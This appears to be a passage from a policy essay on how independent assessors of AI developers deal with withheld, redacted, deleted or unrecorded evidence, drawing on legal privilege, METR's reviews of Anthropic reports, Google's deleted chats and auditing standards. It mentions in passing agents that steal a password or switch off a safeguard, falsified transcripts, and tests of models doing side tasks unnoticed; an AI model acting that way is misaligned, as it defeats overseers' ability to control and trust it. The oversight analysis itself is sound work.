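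Even a very good reader has to know what to look for. METR added its scan for falsified transcripts only on the third visit, after follow-up work had found examples that an earlier scan for deception had missed. OpenAI, which used AI to review millions of past model runs, similarly reported that hindsight had improved its recall of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Assessors should therefore keep the evidence and the scanning software ready to reuse, because the next incident may suggest a search that nobody had thought of before.

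## Evidence withheld, redacted, destroyed or never written down

Even a perfect search can't find a document that isn't in the collection. The developer may have withheld it, the developer's systems may have deleted it, or nobody may have written it. The assessor's report may also leave out evidence that the assessor saw, such as the checklist answers that METR could not publish in 2025.

The remedy depends on why the evidence is missing. Withheld evidence still exists, so a new law or agreement could make it available. Redacted evidence has had at least one independent reader. If the developer has destroyed a record, the assessor needs another source for the same facts. If nobody made a record, the only source may be someone's memory.

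### Privilege and trade secrets

In American law, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. The related work-product rule protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer about an agent that stole a password, the company can withhold the email, but the engineer must still say what the agent did if asked under oath. An assessor who can't see a lawyer's memo about an incident should therefore ask for the logs and the names of the people involved.

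A company can't withhold a routine report from a lawsuit simply by having lawyers commission it. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the security firm Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed a very similar report for business reasons anyway.

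Cases like this help explain why developers fear the compelled disclosure that Charnock and colleagues warn about. For many records, though, sharing them with an assessor adds only modest risk. An ordinary incident report was never privileged, so people suing the developer could already demand it. Once it is shared, they can also seek it from the assessor, and they may learn from the assessor's published findings what to ask for.

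The risk is much greater for privileged documents. A company that voluntarily shows legal advice to an outsider usually waives the privilege, and its opponents can then demand the advice. The protection for work product is harder to lose. In 2010 an appeals court let Dow Chemical keep it for material shown to its auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte was not an opponent and had to keep the material confidential. An AI assessor bound to secrecy is in a similar position, but less so if it publishes detailed reports every quarter. The appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, held in 2012 that sharing privileged documents with the government waived the privilege, even though the government had promised confidentiality.

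Trade secrets keep their legal protection if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a developer can show them to an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The main practical risk is a leak. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes AI companies' fear that assessors working inside them could take secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two companies at once. Trade secrecy may justify some such precautions, but it is a weak reason to refuse a trusted assessor all access.

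### How banks share privileged documents

A 2006 law, section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, lets anyone give privileged information to a banking supervisor as part of its supervision without waiving the privilege against anyone else. It covers federal, state and foreign banking authorities, and Congress later added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The law creates no new privilege, so a bank can't protect a record that wasn't already privileged by sending it to an examiner.

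Nothing similar appears to protect AI assessments. METR is a private nonprofit, not a banking supervisor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract could require the assessor to warn the developer of any legal demand and ask the court for confidential treatment. This is worth doing, but a contract can't bind a judge or a litigant who hasn't signed it. Anthropic avoids the problem by not giving METR access to privileged communications. That is understandable under present law, but it lets staff keep a discussion from METR by copying in a lawyer.

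A new law could protect material given to private assessors as well as government examiners. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send analyses of medical errors to private organisations on a federal list, and the law makes those analyses privileged. The privilege doesn't cover patients' original medical records. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's candid analysis of an incident and the assessor's notes, while leaving logs and test results available to the courts. The verifiers in the proposed FRONTIER Act would need government licences, which would make it easy to define who could receive protected material.

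### Judging what a developer has removed

If an assessor has read evidence but can't publish it, readers depend on the assessor's account of what is missing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, offers a useful method. Anthropic had made five redactions in its public report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR, which had the full text, judged them by four criteria:

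1. **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that one redacted passage contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. But the redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

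Counting redactions misses information that a developer never included in its report. Anthropic told METR privately that a scan for training tasks that might encourage power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also said that a test of the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. Anthropic's report mentioned neither fact, so no redaction showed that they were missing. METR did not review whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave out each piece of private information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on non-public evidence even though the report it reviewed had no specific redactions. Assessors should list important omissions as well as redactions.

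An accurate public summary can also hide how uncertain the developer is. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR was right, because the public wording implied that a factor above two had been ruled out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

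METR puts a redaction summary at the top of its reports, and the summaries differ a lot. In that review, METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave a similar assurance but acknowledged that it had not mentioned every interesting supporting detail that companies had removed. Deciding which redactions were important enough to mention was a subjective judgment.

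The summary for METR's study of research speed at Anthropic was much less reassuring. Redaction had removed most of the study's key evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

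METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore do more harm, because other experts might have read the same figures differently. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She doubts that anyone can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgments, because the science of how AI might escape human control is young and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk.

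Anthropic's reason for the redactions still deserves weight, because helping other developers move faster could increase the risk METR was studying. A second group of experts could read the redacted evidence in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with METR. This would test METR's interpretation without giving the evidence to rivals.

### Who controls the published report

The terms for the study of research speed let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but for the METR team now working inside the company, it can require redactions only in categories set in advance. METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report.

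OpenAI's November 2026 agreements let it redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. The terms for Apollo Research, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

| Assessment | What the developer can redact | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Any non-public information about itself | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
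| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Any non-public information beyond the agreed description of the work | How significant the redactions were |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether findings depended on redacted information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether the redactions were justified |
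| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |

The ban on removing unfavourable findings is less protective than it sounds, because an embarrassing fact about an unreleased model will usually also be confidential. A list of categories gives the assessor firmer grounds to object. Delay can be reasonable if OpenAI needs time to fix a security flaw, but the agreement should limit the delay, or a finding could come out after the company has replaced the model it concerns.

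Assessors had to negotiate for the right to publish their findings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outsiders should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. Another person told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

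*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that its previous assessors choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and that assessors could say when it had made large cuts.

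Anthropic confirmed in its own reply that it wanted a veto over some reports, so the evidence for this isn't limited to anonymous accounts of the negotiation, which can be one-sided. A new firm may well misunderstand a complicated system, and Anthropic should be able to point out the firm's mistakes, but it doesn't need a right of approval to do that. Readers who know that a favourable report needed Anthropic's approval can't tell whether it reflects good practice or Anthropic's refusal to approve anything worse.

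### Deleted records and the duty to keep them

Under American law, a company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if its normal rules would delete them. Before then, routine deletion is usually legal unless another law requires the company to keep the records. The Supreme Court acknowledged in 2005 that such deletion policies are common in business, when it overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction over the shredding of Enron documents.

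Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a company fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, loses them as a result, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge can presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them.

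In case (e), the April log was deleted under a general 30-day rule before anyone had read it. If the developer had no reason to expect a lawsuit, it broke no duty under Rule 37(e). Even if it did expect one, its failure to suspend deletion would look more like carelessness than intent. The assessor likewise has no good reason to presume that the log was damaging.

The assessor should first try to replace the missing log, as a court would. A backup may contain a copy, or the safeguard may have kept its own record of when it was off. For future assessments, the assessor needs an agreement that the developer will preserve logs, because a voluntary assessment doesn't create a duty to keep them. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days and the assessor comes every 90, the remaining logs will cover only a third of the period. If the developer kept them for 120 days, the assessor would have a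 month to copy or read the oldest ones.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's antitrust cases are unusually good evidence that people communicate differently when they expect others to read their messages. In March 2023 Judge James Donato ruled on the company's handling of internal chats in lawsuits over its app store, including one by the games company Epic. Google's system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours by default. Google told more than 350 employees to preserve evidence for the lawsuits, but let each decide whether to turn on chat history.

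Donato found that staff regularly discussed matters relevant to the lawsuits in chats, and that some deliberately moved sensitive subjects to chats that the system would delete. He concluded that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of this evidence. At Epic's trial that December, he told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have been unfavourable to Google.

In a 2024 decision about Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no penalty for the deleted chats because they made no difference to his finding that Google had broken the law. In a 2025 case about online advertising, Judge Leonie Brinkema criticised Google for misusing attorney-client privilege, and said that this and the deleted chats might well deserve sanctions.

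These rulings can't show what the deleted messages said or how many concerns employees never wrote down. Enough evidence survived for Google to lose all three cases. But an AI developer that expects lawsuits has the same incentives, and its engineers may learn the same habits. An assessor should ask for the default deletion setting of every chat system and any training staff receive on what not to write.

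### Does wide access make staff less candid?

Developers can argue that the Google cases are a reason to give outsiders less access. If engineers expect an assessor to read every message, they may stop mentioning a faulty monitor in chat, whether as a joke or as a warning to colleagues. The developer would then know less about its own problems, and the assessor would find fewer signs of them in the records even though the company had become less safe.

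The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in 1974, when President Nixon refused to hand over tapes of his conversations. It accepted that people who expect their remarks to become public "may well temper candor". But it ordered him to produce the tapes, partly because it doubted that advisers would hold back over the small chance that a criminal court would need their conversations. This reasoning is weaker for AI developers, because an assessor who works in the office may read staff messages every week.

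A developer can be required to preserve what its staff write. Such a requirement would have stopped Google's chats from disappearing, but engineers could still talk in person instead of writing. The requirement works much better for agent logs and test results, which computers create automatically.

Protected reporting channels can recover some of what people are reluctant to put in ordinary messages. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over a million reports. Many people will evidently describe their own mistakes in writing if the reader can't punish them, though nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

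On balance, the candour objection is a good reason not to give assessors routine access to everybody's messages, especially while litigants might obtain whatever the assessor copies, but a poor reason to withhold logs, test results or lists of models. A law like the one for banks would weaken the objection further for privileged documents, because staff could be frank with the company's lawyers without worrying that their words could be used in court because an assessor had seen them.

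The engineer in case (d) may have written nothing down because she felt a hunch wasn't worth an email, not because she was thinking about lawsuits. A duty to preserve records can't help if she never made one, and a duty to write down every doubt would mostly produce defensive memos. The developer could instead ask all its safety engineers each quarter which failure worries them most, and have the replies go straight to the assessor without names. The question should go to several teams at once, so that managers can't easily guess who wrote a reply.

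### How an assessor should report the gaps

A scope limitation is a restriction that stops an assessor from obtaining evidence it needs for a conclusion. The international standard ISA 705 sets out how financial auditors report one. It covers causes outside the company's control, such as a fire that destroys the accounts, as well as cases where the auditor arrived too late to watch the annual stock count or managers refused access.

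The auditor first looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none, the auditor's opinion depends on how much of the accounts the gap could affect. If the possible effects are material but confined to one area, such as the value of the stock, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects of the gap. If the effects could be material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion. When the gap exists because managers restricted the audit, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction and normally take a refusal to the board. If the restriction remains and its possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is legal and practicable.

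An AI assessor could write something equally plain. Suppose that in case (e) the assessor arrives on 9 June to examine the period since 1 April. Its statement could be:

> We found no sign that an agent switched off a safeguard between 10 May and 9 June 2026, the only part of the period for which agent logs still existed. We reach no conclusion about 1 April to 9 May, because the developer's systems had deleted the logs for those dates under a 30-day rule and we could not replace them from any other source.

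An "except for" statement would be misleading here because logs are missing for 39 of the 70 days, though it would be reasonable if only two days were missing. If the developer had the logs but refused to hand them over, the second sentence should report the refusal and the reason given.

METR calls some of its redaction summaries "qualified", a word that auditors use for scope limitations. But a redaction summary covers evidence that METR read and can't show readers, while a scope limitation covers evidence that the assessor never obtained, so a report may need both.

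The assessor can't report a gap it doesn't know about, so if the engineer in case (d) never tells anyone else about her concern, no statement of this kind will mention it. The assessor can still say that it interviewed all 12 members of the monitoring team in private.
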